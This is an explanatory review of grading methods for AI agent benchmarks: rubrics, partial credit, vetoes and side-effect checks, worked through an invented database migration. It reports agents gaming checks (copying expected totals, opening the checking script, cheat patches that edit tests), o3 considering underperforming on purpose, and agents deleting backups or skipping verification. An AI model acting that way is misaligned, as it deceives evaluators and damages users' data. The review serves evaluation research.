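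Sharma and colleagues appear to say that this breach occurred in 128 of the 140 episodes, which allows a rough estimate. If so, only 12 episodes were free of it, and at least 46 of the 58 perfect ones must have contained it. Nearly all of the 48 would then include the formal breach, whatever else was wrong with them. The breach was also much more common with Claude than with the other models. GPT-4.1 committed it 29 times and o4-mini never did, so the 83% may be a poor guide to other models.

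The remaining breaches vary in seriousness. Claude did arithmetic in its messages 11 times instead of using the calculator tool, and 30 times it did not look up a record again after changing it. In the airline example that Sharma and colleagues describe in detail, the requirement for a second lookup came from the predicted steps, so it is debatable whether the agent broke a rule. The breach that would worry a company most was o4-mini changing a customer's account without verifying the customer's identity, which happened seven times. If the customer is genuine, the database ends up the same with or without that check.

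People checked 13 of the message-rule violations that AgentPex flagged and found no false alarms, but the sample was small and came only from the telecom tasks.

### Sound results reached by luck

A flaw in the test itself can let an agent pass by luck. Cao and colleagues found that tau-Bench's simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message. The agent then had no chance to carry out the action, but some of these episodes still passed.

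In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) looked for lucky successes among 1,136 coding episodes in which the agent's code had passed the tests. The episodes came from eight models on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Their software labels each step as exploring, implementing, verifying or bookkeeping. For each task, it merges several other passing episodes into a branching map of known routes to a solution. It then scores the episode out of 100, based on how much of a known route it covers and how orderly the work was. For example, an agent loses points if it keeps repeating a failed action.

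Passing episodes that score below 47 are "Lucky Passes". There were 122 of them, or 10.7%, and the rate ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. The researchers' software sorted them into five groups:

| What happened | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated similar attempts until one worked | 42 |
| The fix was incomplete, but the tests didn't notice | 41 |
| The agent made a quick fix and never checked it | 19 |
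| The agent took a valid but unusual route | 15 |
| The agent explored far more than it needed to | 5 |

The end product hides only some of this luck. The 41 incomplete fixes have faults in the code, which a stricter test or a careful maintainer could find without the transcript. The 15 unusual routes aren't faults. In the remaining 66 episodes, or 5.8% of the passes, the code may well be fine and only the way of working was poor.

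The cutoff of 47 is also somewhat arbitrary. On a separate pilot set, Sahoo and colleagues found that a score of 46.4 best separated passing episodes from failing ones. They rounded this up to 47 and applied it to a different scoring formula, which includes 10 points for passing. A Lucky Pass is thus roughly an episode that passed but otherwise resembles a failure. Moving the cutoff by a few points would change the 10.7% figure.

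### Why the rates run from 2% to 83%

*OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 31,135 passing episodes of tool-use tasks and labelled the process as faulty in 2,904 of them. In some, the agent wrote data before resolving an ambiguity, and in others it continued despite seeing an error.

| Study | What counts as a hidden fault | Episodes counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A violation that final-state grading missed | All 3,195 | 2.0% |
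| Liu and colleagues | Any of five kinds of process fault | 31,135 passes | 9.3% |
| Sahoo and colleagues | A low score for the way of working | 1,136 passes | 10.7% |
| Cao and colleagues | Any of six failures of policy, accuracy or service | Passes, by model and type of task | 27% to 78% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Any broken rule or skipped step | 58 perfect scores | 83% |

The different denominators explain little of the spread. Final-state grading passed 2,514 of the NFTBench episodes, so the 63 episodes are 2.5% of the passes. The false acceptance rate is 8.5%, their share of the 744 episodes that the full grader failed.

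The definition of a fault matters far more. The constraints in NFTBench mostly concern who owns or controls something. AgentPex uses about a hundred rules, some of them about tone, and an agent has many chances to break one in a long conversation. If an agent had a 98% chance of keeping each of 100 rules, independently of the others, it would break at least one in 87% of its episodes. So the high rate is compatible with an agent that nearly always follows each rule.

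The rate also depends on how much the ordinary grading covers. Wang and colleagues' final-state check includes some of the constraints and the agent's decision to finish, refuse or ask, so it misses fewer faults than a check of the goal alone would.

Which episodes are selected can change the figure just as much. Liu and colleagues labelled 1,765 of the 1,904 passing episodes that showed signs of high risk as faulty (92.7%), compared with 9.3% overall. Their labels differed from human annotators' labels on 6.7% of a 300-episode sample, and errors of that size could change the 9.3% figure considerably. Of these studies, NFTBench probably comes closest to measuring hidden harm, but only for tokens on a simulated blockchain.

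### Whether a success is a success however the agent reached it

Some people would object that most of this doesn't matter, a position Kirgis and colleagues describe as the principle that "a win is a win". On this view, succeeding through an unforeseen shortcut is a sign of ability, graders shouldn't dictate an agent's methods, and anyone worried about harmful actions can test for them separately.

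There are good reasons for this view. People don't reject a working repair because the programmer needed nine attempts, and 15 of the Lucky Passes were solutions that took an unusual route. When Claude adds up two fares correctly without the calculator, it saves a step. Sharma and colleagues concede that this can look like a benefit rather than a fault. They suggest that developers distinguish instructions an agent must obey from advice, which most prompts don't do.

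Kirgis and colleagues reply that the objection confuses evaluation with deployment. A benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so a success should be judged by whether the agent could repeat it after a small change in the environment. A copied answer fails this test because, without the website it came from, the agent would have to do the research. They also point to episodes in which o3 considered doing badly on purpose in a test of its abilities and then answered honestly. An evaluator would want to know that o3 had considered this, even though its answers were fine.

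The reply is weaker for untidy work. If Lucky Passes were a sign of low ability, we would expect models with a larger share of them to pass less often, but the figures from Sahoo and colleagues show no clear pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of its attempts, and 18.7% of those passes were lucky. GPT-4o passed 34.9%, and 4.1% of those were lucky. A direct test would be to rerun the same tasks under slightly different conditions and see whether solvers with Lucky Passes fail more often than those with tidy ones.

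Sahoo and colleagues are also concerned because developers often train new models on episodes that passed. A training set that keeps every pass will include the lucky and copied ones as examples to imitate. It seems plausible that this teaches the new models bad habits, though they didn't test this.

The objection doesn't work for harm. In the invented migration, the company lost a backup however well the migration went, and a separate safety test wouldn't restore it. Temporary violations are less clear-cut. If the agent had restored the backup, the company would have lost nothing, but only because nothing else went wrong while the backup was missing.

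It also doesn't work for end products that are valuable only because of how somebody made them. The point of reconciling the totals is to find out whether any records went missing, which copied totals can't show. Similarly, a copied scientific figure can't show whether the scripts work, which was the reason for reproducing it. A company can at least avoid the argument by stating in the task that the agent must compute the totals from the migrated records. A copied file then fails the task as written, although the grader still needs evidence of where the totals came from.

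## Milestone rubrics and partial credit

With a rubric, a grader can score the source of the reconciliation totals separately from the records and the file, so an agent that copied the totals loses some points even if its file is correct.

Benchmark designers also use rubrics because pass-or-fail grades give little information on tasks that agents rarely finish. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepRed, a set of ten exercises in which an agent tries to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer. In preliminary tests, no agent gained full control of any machine, so a pass-or-fail score would have been zero for every model. With credit for intermediate steps, the ten models in the main test scored between 5% and 35%.

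### Who writes the criteria

*DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 assignments in private equity and investment banking, which it estimates take a professional an average of 27.1 hours each. Finance professionals wrote an average of 84 criteria per assignment, each labeled output, workflow or judgment. Output criteria cover whether the calculations and conclusions are right, workflow criteria cover whether the agent found and used the relevant evidence, and judgment criteria cover whether that evidence supports its decisions. In one acquisition task, the buyer could choose the closing date, and moving it would have cut the required offer by $1.25 million. In several attempts, leading models found that the buyer could choose the date but missed the saving. A rubric with separate workflow and judgment criteria can give such an attempt partial credit for finding the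 buyer's right to choose, without giving it credit for the decision.

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI wrote much longer rubrics for *PaperBench* (2025), in which agents must reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The rubrics, written with help from the papers' own authors, contain 8,316 individually graded requirements, or about 416 per paper.

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its collaborators, has 108 computer tasks with an average of 27.25 checkpoints each. In one, the agent files an expense claim using emails, a bank's website and an old reimbursement portal. A small group of trained annotators designed most of the tasks and their grading. A coding agent then wrote tests for each rubric, two people completed the task, and several leading agents attempted it. The team looked for loopholes and for correct solutions that the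 checks would reject. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the check covers only the waypoints, an agent could get credit for a driving route.

Language models now write many rubrics. In *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 wrote most of the criteria for 200 long web tasks, such as using several websites to plan a trip, and one of the researchers checked every criterion. Each task has 3 to 12 criteria, with an average of 6.1.

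In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) automated more of the process. Their software writes inspection programs for 33 desktop applications and then generates tasks that those programs can check. To find faults in the programs, it has a strong agent attempt about 15 fairly easy tasks per application. A language model and the inspection program both grade the results. If they disagree and the program is at fault, the software repairs the program.

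*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) uses general rules that people write once and a language model then applies to each task to produce grading criteria. Each criterion must include a word-for-word quotation from the task, and a script rejects any criterion whose quotation doesn't appear in the task. This makes it harder for the model to invent requirements, but the script can't detect requirements the model left out.

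### Where graders find the evidence

*OSWORLD 2.0* scores each checkpoint on the final state, so the agent can do the work in any order. Scripts do most of the checking. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judges questions such as whether an email suits its context. These judgments make up 11.53% of the total score and never more than half of the score for any one task. In a validation on 20 tasks, the model matched human verdicts on 98.5% of the checkpoints it judged.

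In DeepRed, Al-Kaswan and colleagues take their checkpoints from published solutions. Each machine has one known way in, so the checkpoints form a sequence, such as identifying a service, recovering a password, gaining access and taking full control. Because the transcripts are long, one language model summarises each one and another uses the summary to judge which checkpoints the agent reached. An agent that found a different way in could miss checkpoints it didn't need. The researchers saw no such case when they graded by hand, but they note that a machine with several solutions would need a separate sequence for each.

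The transcript and the final state can give different results for the same milestone. Suppose the migration agent has all the customer records in the new database at step 200 and wipes half of them at step 350. The transcript shows that it reached the milestone "all records are in the new database", but the final state doesn't. Jang and colleagues asked their human graders whether the agent met each criterion at some point during the trajectory. A criterion should specify whether that is enough or whether the milestone must still hold at the end.

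*Live checks.* A grader can also inspect the environment while the agent works. Qin and colleagues mention WebCanvas, a web benchmark that scores key states as the agent reaches them. In the migration, a script could check for the backup folder every 20 steps. It would detect that the folder was missing at step 280, even if the agent restored it at step 300. The script could also stop the agent before it did anything worse. However, the script needs access to the environment during the run and would miss a folder that disappeared and came back between two checks.

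Some benchmarks combine different kinds of evidence. Hahn and colleagues have graders look at the finished deliverable along with the sources, tool results, calculations and revisions behind it.

| Source | Criteria per task | Who writes them | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OSWORLD 2.0* | 27.25 on average | Mostly trained annotators | Final state, in any order |
| Wei and colleagues | 6.9 on average | Software | Final state |
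| Al-Kaswan and colleagues | One sequence per machine | Researchers, from published solutions | Summary of the transcript |
| Jang and colleagues | 6.1 on average | Mostly a language model, with human checks | Full transcript |
| Qin and colleagues | 8 (median) | A language model following human rules | Transcript, sometimes with the official test result |
| Hahn and colleagues | 84 on average | Finance professionals | Deliverable and transcript |
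| *PaperBench* | About 416 on average | Researchers and the papers' authors | Submitted code and the results of rerunning it |

Sometimes the evidence for a criterion is missing. The judge that Qin and colleagues use can answer yes, no or "abstain", and abstentions don't count towards the score. On SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, it abstained on 42.1% of criteria. The researchers paired successful and failed attempts at the same task, and in 58 of 74 pairs both attempts got the same score. The logs often didn't show what the official tests later found.

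### From verdicts to a score

Let criterion i be worth w_i points, and let v_i be the share of those points that the agent earns, which is 0 or 1 if the criterion is pass-or-fail. Let A be the set of criteria that apply to the episode. The weighted score is

score = (sum of w_i × v_i over A) / (sum of w_i over A).

Wei and colleagues weight every check equally, so their score is the number of checks passed divided by the total. The stricter *all-criteria-met* score is 1 if every v_i equals 1, and 0 otherwise.

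Partial credit and completion rates can be far apart. On *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the credit but completed 20.6% of the tasks. On the desktop tasks from Wei and colleagues, GPT-5.4 averaged 88.4% partial credit and completed 68.3% of the tasks. The choice of score can also change how models rank. On *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% vs. 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% vs. 18.2%).

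An earlier benchmark combined the two in one number. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on office work in a simulated software company, using the formula

score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × C,

where C is 1 if the agent met every checkpoint and 0 if it didn't. An agent that misses even one checkpoint therefore stays below 0.5, and completing the task takes it straight to 1. The best agent at publication, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24.0% of the tasks and scored 34.4%, which implies that it earned about 45% of the available points.

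Qin and colleagues apply a milder version of this penalty by adding the official test result to the checklist as one more criterion. In one of their examples, the log supports all nine other criteria but the official test fails, so the episode scores 9 out of 10. If C depended on the official test, the 2024 formula would give the same episode 0.5.

The number of criteria also affects the weights, sometimes by accident. Suppose someone writes eight checks on the customer tables and two on the reconciliation file, all worth the same. The tables then make up 80% of the score, perhaps only because they were easy to check. *PaperBench* avoids this problem by arranging its requirements as a tree. Graders mark each of the smallest requirements as pass or fail, and each larger requirement gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. If the tables and the reconciliation file were two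 branches with equal weight, each would make up half of the score however many checks it contained.

### Rules for writing criteria

Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier, an automated judge for web tasks, and learned in the process how rubrics go wrong. They estimate that better rubrics alone produced about half of the verifier's improvement in agreement with people, though they call this evidence anecdotal. They recommend several rules.

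Adding requirements that the user didn't ask for can turn a pass into a fail. One task asked the agent to find a live music event in Nashville and songs by any of its performers. An early rubric also had criteria for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had requested. The agent got 5 points out of 9 and failed, but without those criteria it got 5 out of 6 and passed.

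**A rubric should penalise each mistake only once.** Another task asked for the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest last name. The agent chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then looked up Timberlake's net worth. It lost points for the wrong name but not for the lookup, which was reasonable given the name it had chosen. By contrast, Hahn and colleagues report that an early error about a company's earnings can spread to its debt capacity, fees and valuation, so they warn against treating the number of failed checks as the number of separate mistakes.

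**Some criteria should be conditional.** A user wanted the price of a window seat on a direct flight, or to be told if there was no such flight. The price criterion applied only if such a flight existed. It did, and the agent earned 1 of the 4 points for the price and 10 of 13 overall. If there had been no flight and the agent had said so, the total would have excluded those 4 points, and the agent would have scored 9 out of 9.

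**The rubric should be written before the grader sees the episode.** When a single model call wrote the rubric and scored the episode, the criteria tended to be ones the agent had already met. The Universal Verifier now writes the rubric from the task alone. Qin and colleagues do the same, and also withhold the reference solution so that the rubric doesn't favour one way of doing the task.

Once it has the rubric, the Universal Verifier selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and computes a *process score* with the weighted formula above. The score measures how well the agent worked given the obstacles it met. If a website requires a login that the agent doesn't have, the agent can still get full marks by clearly reporting this. The agent loses points if it gives up after one failed attempt or claims something that the screenshots contradict.

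An agent can earn a high process score without giving the user what they wanted. The agent that looked up Timberlake did most of the steps properly but still gave the wrong answer. The Universal Verifier therefore makes a separate yes-or-no judgment about whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The Universal Verifier also runs a separate search for side effects, because nobody can list every possible kind of damage in advance. In one case, the user asked the agent only to compare shipping options for a car part, and the agent put the part in the shopping cart. No criterion covered that, so the verifier added one. Jang and colleagues' judge considers one criterion at a time and is instructed to ignore any other implicit requirement, so it would miss damage that the rubric doesn't mention. *OSWORLD 2.0* has eight kinds of safety check for some of its tasks, including one for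 leaked passwords and keys, but reports the results separately from the score.

### Scoring the database migration

The rubric below applies these rules to the migration. The points are invented, and the last column is for an episode in which all the records arrived, the agent copied the totals, and it deleted the backup folder.

| Criterion | Evidence | Points | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new database contains every record from the old one, unchanged | Final state and an untouched export | 4 | 4 |
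| The reconciliation file gives a total for every region | Final state | 1 | 1 |
| The agent computed the totals from the migrated records | Transcript | 2 | 0 |
| Files outside the migration are unchanged | First and last states | 2 | 0 |
| The final report lists any records that the agent couldn't migrate | Final report and database | 1 | Doesn't apply |

The agent earns 5 of the 9 points that apply, a score of 0.56. Its all-criteria-met score is 0, and the formula from *TheAgentCompany* gives 0.28. If half the customers had been missing, the last criterion would also have applied, and an agent that did not mention the missing customers would have scored 1 out of 10.

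The second criterion deliberately doesn't require the totals to match the old system's. If it did, an agent that lost some customers and then added up the rest correctly would lose points twice for the same mistake.

The weights can determine which of two flawed agents scores higher. Suppose another agent loses half the customers but computes the totals honestly, leaves the backup alone and reports the missing records. It gets 6 points out of 10, slightly more than the agent that moved every record. If complete records were worth 5 points instead of 4, the order would reverse, with scores of 0.55 for the honest agent and 0.60 for the other. People could reasonably disagree about which order is right, so the company should choose the weights before it sees either episode.

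The score also depends on what the judge can see. A judge with only the final state and the untouched export can't decide the third or fourth criterion. If it abstains on both, the agent that copied the totals and deleted the backup scores 5 out of 5. Qin and colleagues therefore also report the share of applicable criteria that the judge could decide, which here would be two of four.

### How well rubric verdicts match people's

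Jang and colleagues tested their rubric judge on 120 episodes by Claude Opus 4.6. People and a language model each marked every criterion as met or not met. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.788 for individual criteria and 0.849 for whether the agent had met all of a task's criteria. A judge from an earlier benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, gives one verdict on the whole trajectory, and its kappa was 0.508.

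The comparison probably favours the rubric judge, so it may overstate the large advantage it shows for rubrics. The only human labels Jang and colleagues describe are the marks on the rubric's own criteria. If a successful episode is one in which people marked every criterion as met, the rubric judge is answering the same questions as the people. The other judge is not given those questions. It may fail an agent for a real fault that the rubric leaves out, and the comparison would count that verdict as an error.

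The published precision, recall and accuracy fit this explanation. They imply that the single-verdict judge rejected about 30% of the episodes labelled as successes, while the rubric judge rejected 3%. Their false acceptance rates were much closer, at about 17% and 13% respectively. But missing information could also explain the rejections. According to Rosset and colleagues, the Online-Mind2Web judge sees only some of the screenshots and doesn't see the agent's final answer. Many of these web tasks ask for a summary at the end, so the judge may have rejected good episodes because it couldn't see the summary.

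The two judges may not have been scored against the same labels. The same figures imply that about 57% of episodes counted as successes in the single-verdict comparison and about 54% in the rubric comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In a cleaner test, people would give an overall verdict before seeing the rubric.

Agreement was higher for whole tasks than for single criteria, even though one wrong verdict can change the result for a task. The judge missed 4% of the criteria that people marked as met. If those misses had been spread evenly, about 22% of the fully successful episodes would have lost at least one criterion, but only 3% did. Most of the misses must therefore have been in episodes that failed anyway.

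Qin and colleagues came closer to the cleaner test by having five people rate progress in 96 episodes, and compare episodes of the same task, before they saw the checklist. The checklist score agreed with their preferences in 73.0% of the comparisons, against 61.3% for a single overall score from the same judge model. It also correlated more strongly with their progress ratings (0.38 against 0.22), but the confidence intervals overlap considerably. Rubrics still seem to help when people judge independently, but the evidence is much weaker than the kappas of 0.849 and 0.508 suggest.

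Human ratings of progress are themselves an unreliable standard. The raters in that study agreed only moderately with each other. Working from the logs alone, they gave episodes that passed the official tests an average of 8.86 out of 10 and episodes that failed an average of 7.88.

Rosset and colleagues found a similar difficulty when two people judged the same episodes. The kappa between them was 0.57 on whether the agent achieved the user's goal and 0.45 on whether it worked well. The Universal Verifier's process score had a kappa of 0.43 with the human labels, so it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. These people could see the unscored rubric, so their judgments weren't fully independent of it either.

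Agreement was higher in DeepRed, where the checkpoints are concrete technical events. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had two people grade each of 60 transcripts, and the two graders agreed with an average kappa of 0.78. The best automatic combination used Gemini 3 Flash to summarise and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge, and it reached a kappa of 0.72 with the human graders. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries instead, the same judge's kappa fell to −0.26, worse than chance. The researchers suspect that weak summaries lose or distort the technical evidence before the judge sees it.

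## Where partial credit misleads

The agent that copied the totals and deleted the backup folder scored 0.56 on the migration rubric. If the rubric's author hadn't thought to include a criterion about other files, the same episode would have scored 0.71 (5 of 7 points).

### Damage and shortcuts that cost nothing

Listing what a task should produce is much easier than listing everything an agent might break along the way. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents series of related bugs to fix in the same code. In one series, the correct fix for a bug changed four files, but the agent also rewrote three unrelated ones. A later bug involved two of those three files, and all eight tests for that bug failed. A checklist for the earlier bug would probably not have mentioned the three files.

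An agent can also meet a criterion in form only. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 11 professional projects, where each subtask builds on the agent's own earlier files. In one project, the client corrected a payment from 4,841.5 to 4,249.2 (in units of 10,000 yuan). One agent put the new amount in a change note but left the old amount in the schedule used for the calculations. It would get full marks on a criterion such as "records the correction". In an audit project, all seven agents passed the criteria about the reviewer's issues, but only four passed the check that the changes had reached the other affected documents.

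The copied reconciliation file has the same problem, since it does give a total for every region. Rubric authors can look for such gaps by grading deliberately bad work, although this only covers the cheats that someone has thought of. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 coding tasks, 30 of which come with "cheat" patches that the grader must fail. Some edit the tests, and others treat the graded inputs as special cases. For the migration, the company could plant an episode with copied totals and check that it loses points.

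### Progress that the agent later undoes

A grader that gives credit as soon as the agent reaches a milestone may credit work that no longer exists at the end. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, graded runs of up to three hours every 30 minutes, so they could see when work was lost. In 65 runs, mostly in games and puzzles, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at 30 or 60 minutes. More runs improved, with 267 of 693 gaining more than 0.05 after the first half hour.

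*SWE-MILE*, a training method for coding agents, deals with this by rewarding changes in progress. If Φ_t measures progress after step t, the reward for that step is

r_t = Φ_t − Φ_(t−1).

*SWE-MILE* (2026) notes that an agent that breaks something and then repairs it is penalized for the damage before it is rewarded for the repair. Apart from a limit on large single-step changes in test results, the rewards add up to the difference between final and initial progress. An agent that moves all the customer records and then wipes them therefore ends up with no net reward. Likewise, an agent that deletes the backup folder at step 260 and restores it at step 300 loses no reward overall, however risky those forty steps were.

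### One mistake charged many times, and good routes marked down

Suppose the migration rubric had a separate criterion for each of ten regional totals, and the agent used the wrong exchange rate throughout. It would fail all ten criteria because of one mistake.

Rosset and colleagues' rule is that a rubric should penalise each mistake only once, so the agent would lose points only for choosing the wrong rate. This helps show what the agent is bad at. But the company still gets ten wrong totals, so a grader who wants to know whether the work is usable should probably mark the totals wrong too, as *DeliverBench* does.

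An agent can also lose credit for doing the task in an unexpected way. If the rubric's writer assumed that the agent would export the old database to a file, an agent that transferred the records directly would miss the milestone "export file exists". To prevent this, *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write several plans for the task and keeps a milestone only if more than half of the valid plans include it. That helps with odd requirements, but a milestone that appears in three of five valid plans is still kept. The other two plans may work without it, and an agent that followed either of them would still lose credit.

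A more direct remedy is to test the grader on alternative solutions. Vrdoljak and colleagues did this for 35 of their tasks, and the grader had to pass every alternative solution. In the migration, the simplest fix is to drop the export milestone, since the company only needs the records to arrive.

### Small successes that outweigh a fatal failure

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests a simple test for a rubric's weights, which is to calculate the score of an agent that completely fails one essential requirement but does everything else right. On the migration rubric, such agents can still get scores that look fairly good. An agent that deletes the backup but does everything else right scores 7 out of 9, or 0.78, and one that loses half the customers but does everything else right scores 0.60.

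An agent's average score with partial credit can be much higher than its rate of complete success. In the tests by Vrdoljak and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 earned 67.3% of the credit on average but full credit on 26.6% of its runs. The figures were 63.7% and 23.4% for GPT-6 Astra, and 33.5% and 1.0% for Qwen 3.8 Max. On 30 of the tasks from Li and colleagues, the average score across models was 0.653 with partial credit and 0.221 with pass-or-fail grading.

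So an average score is a poor measure of how often an agent finishes the job. That doesn't mean the missing part usually made the rest of the work useless. Li and colleagues instead interpret the gap in their results as evidence that pass-or-fail grading gives no credit for useful progress.

Vrdoljak and colleagues have better evidence on this question because their task authors marked some failures as especially serious. Failing an essential criterion, called a blocker, caps the score, for example at 0.60. Failing a gate, such as the requirement to leave the project's own tests untouched, sets the score to zero. Blockers lowered the score in 7.8% of runs, and gates set it to zero in 2.3%. Without these rules, Opus 5.5 would have averaged only 3.7 points more, and the ranking of the models would have been the same. Most of the missing credit was therefore due to ordinary unfinished work,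 at least by the task authors' standards.

The 2.3% understates how often agents fail gates, though. Only 14 of the 100 tasks had gates, so the 80 zeroed runs are about 16% of the runs on those tasks. Some of the zeroed runs would have scored close to zero anyway.

### Passing every stage but not the task

Some benchmarks test the stages of a task separately. The grader prepares a correct intermediate state, starts the agent there, and checks whether it completes the next stage. The resulting pass rates may not predict how well the agent would do on the whole task.

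*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented example to explain why that's wrong. An agent has to make four repairs, and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when tested separately. If the outcomes are independent, it will complete all four in about 41% of its runs (0.8⁴), even though no repair has become harder. Now suppose it completes all four in only 10% of runs. Independent failures don't explain the gap between 41% and 10%. Earlier edits may have left the code in a bad state, or the agent may have lost track of the goal.

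They propose that benchmarks calculate the prediction first, using the same agent in both kinds of test, and then compare it with what happens. Let q_i be the chance that the agent passes stage i from a prepared state in which all the earlier stages are complete. Then

expected success = q_1 × q_2 × ... × q_n

and

horizon residual = ln(expected success / observed success).

The residual is 0 if the prediction is right. In the example it is ln(0.41 / 0.10), or about 1.41. The residual measures the size of the gap, but finding the cause takes further experiments, such as repairing the code between stages or clearing the agent's history.

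The stage pass rates have to be multiplied separately for each task. Suppose half of all migrations are easy, with a 100% pass rate at each of four stages, and half are hard, with a 60% pass rate at each. The average at every stage is 80%, so multiplying the averages again gives an estimate of 41% overall. But the agent completes all the easy migrations and 13% of the hard ones, or about 56% of the total.

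Data from Jin and colleagues allow a rough version of this comparison. Their agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when all the earlier bugs in the series had correct fixes, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier edits. The share of series in which the agents fixed every bug fell much less, from 20.0% to 17.0%, a residual of about 0.16. With around three bugs per series, 58.9% per bug already implies about 20% for the whole series. Much of the per-bug drop probably comes from series the agent had already failed, where the later bugs started from broken code, so it isn't strong evidence that long tasks make agents worse.

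Other benchmarks may have larger residuals. Peng and colleagues cite SWE-Milestone, where agents score around 80% or higher when they start from prepared states, but the best score in continuous work is 38.03%. Nobody has combined the separate scores into a prediction for the whole, so it's unclear how much of that drop they would fail to predict.

A run can also end better than its stage scores suggest, because agents sometimes repair their own mistakes. In one *DeliverBench* project, Claude Opus 5 scored 0 on the second subtask because it never submitted a required workbook. It noticed the omission during the third subtask, rebuilt the workbook, and ended with the highest final score of the seven agents. This was unusual, as all seven agents averaged 11.3 to 18.5 points lower on the final package than on the subtasks. However, the final grading also included checks that the subtasks lacked,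 such as whether the files agreed with each other.

Stage tests can also miss damage the agent causes. If the grader prepares a fresh copy of the database and its backup before each stage, it restores whatever the agent deleted in the previous one.

### Trying the remedies on the migration

The table applies different scoring rules to three invented episodes. The careless agent moves every record but copies the totals and deletes the backup. The honest agent loses half the customers, reports this, and does everything else properly. The idle agent does nothing and writes no report.

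| Rule | Careless | Honest | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, with 2 points for leaving other files unchanged | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Deduct 2 points for damage to other files | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cap the score at 0.40 if there is damage | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Multiply the score by 0.5 if there is damage | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Veto: damage sets the score to zero | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Veto for damage or missing records | 0 | 0 | 0 |
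| Multiply all the pass-or-fail verdicts together | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Below the top row, leaving other files alone earns no points, so the careless agent can earn 7 points and the other two can earn 8.

**Preservation criteria.** A preservation criterion, which requires something to stay unchanged, is the most direct way to catch the deleted backup, provided the grader compares the first and last states. But if the criterion carries points, the idle agent earns them too. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* prevents this by requiring every weighted criterion to fail when the agent changes nothing, so a requirement to leave the tests alone has to be a gate that carries no points.

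**Negative points.** Deductions let a rubric distinguish small harms from large ones, but an agent can offset them by earning points on other items. With a 2-point deduction, an otherwise perfect agent that deletes the backup still scores 5 out of 7, or 0.71. The scale also needs a rule for totals below zero. *DeliverBench* raises them to zero, which would give the idle agent the same score as one that did none of the work and also deleted the backup. *MA-Bench* (2026), a planning benchmark that includes items for specific wrong moves, keeps negative scores for this reason.

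Multiplying the score by one half means the careless agent can't fully recover its loss by doing well on other criteria. The factor is still a matter of judgment, and a company that needs its backup might want one much closer to zero. Multiplying all the pass-or-fail verdicts together gives the same result as the all-criteria-met score.

**Vetoes.** *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, gives zero if the agent fails any mandatory criterion and at least 0.40 otherwise. It argues that a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm however good its presentation is. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on PowerPoint tasks, argues that such a rule can give zero to an attempt that made real progress. It instead gives proportional credit for critical criteria and limits the penalty for failing the others.

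Both arguments seem right for different kinds of failure. Half a migration may be a useful start, so a veto for missing records discards information. A veto makes more sense for a deleted backup, because finishing the rest of the work doesn't bring it back. Vetoes also increase the effect of the judge's mistakes. If a rubric has five veto items and the judge wrongly fails each one 2% of the time, almost 10% of flawless episodes will score zero.

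Someone also has to decide which errors are fatal. Under the grading instructions in *DUET* (2026), which cover spreadsheet work, correct changes with "meaningful collateral damage" earn 4 to 6 points out of 10, but destroyed data is a critical failure. Deleting the backup arguably fits both descriptions.

**Forbidden events.** ToolSandbox, a 2024 benchmark for agents that use tools, combined milestones with "minefields", events that must not happen. For the migration, two minefields could be opening the checking script and deleting anything outside the migration folder. They would catch steps 130 and 260, and the deletion would count even if the agent later restored the folder. Shi and colleagues check for such events as soon as the agent attempts an action, so their system can stop a dangerous command before it runs. The rules need careful wording so that they allow an agent to delete its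 own temporary files but still catch one that finds the expected totals in some other file.

### A separate search for side effects

All these remedies depend on someone foreseeing the harm, but the Universal Verifier's search for side effects doesn't. It runs after the rubric scoring and adds only side effects that the rubric hasn't already penalised. A side effect lowers the process score according to its severity, and nearly always makes the separate yes-or-no verdict on the outcome a failure.

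In the migration, this search could find the deleted backup even if the rubric didn't mention other files. It would probably miss the copying, because opening a script changes nothing and the user asked for a reconciliation file.

It's hard to say how well such searches work. Across three web benchmarks and two agents, the Universal Verifier recorded at most 0.02 side effects per episode, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 false or unsupported claims. Side effects may be rare when the task is to look something up or fill a shopping cart, but the search could also be missing many of them. An agent with access to a company's files can also do far more damage than one on a shopping website.

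### When the score becomes a training reward

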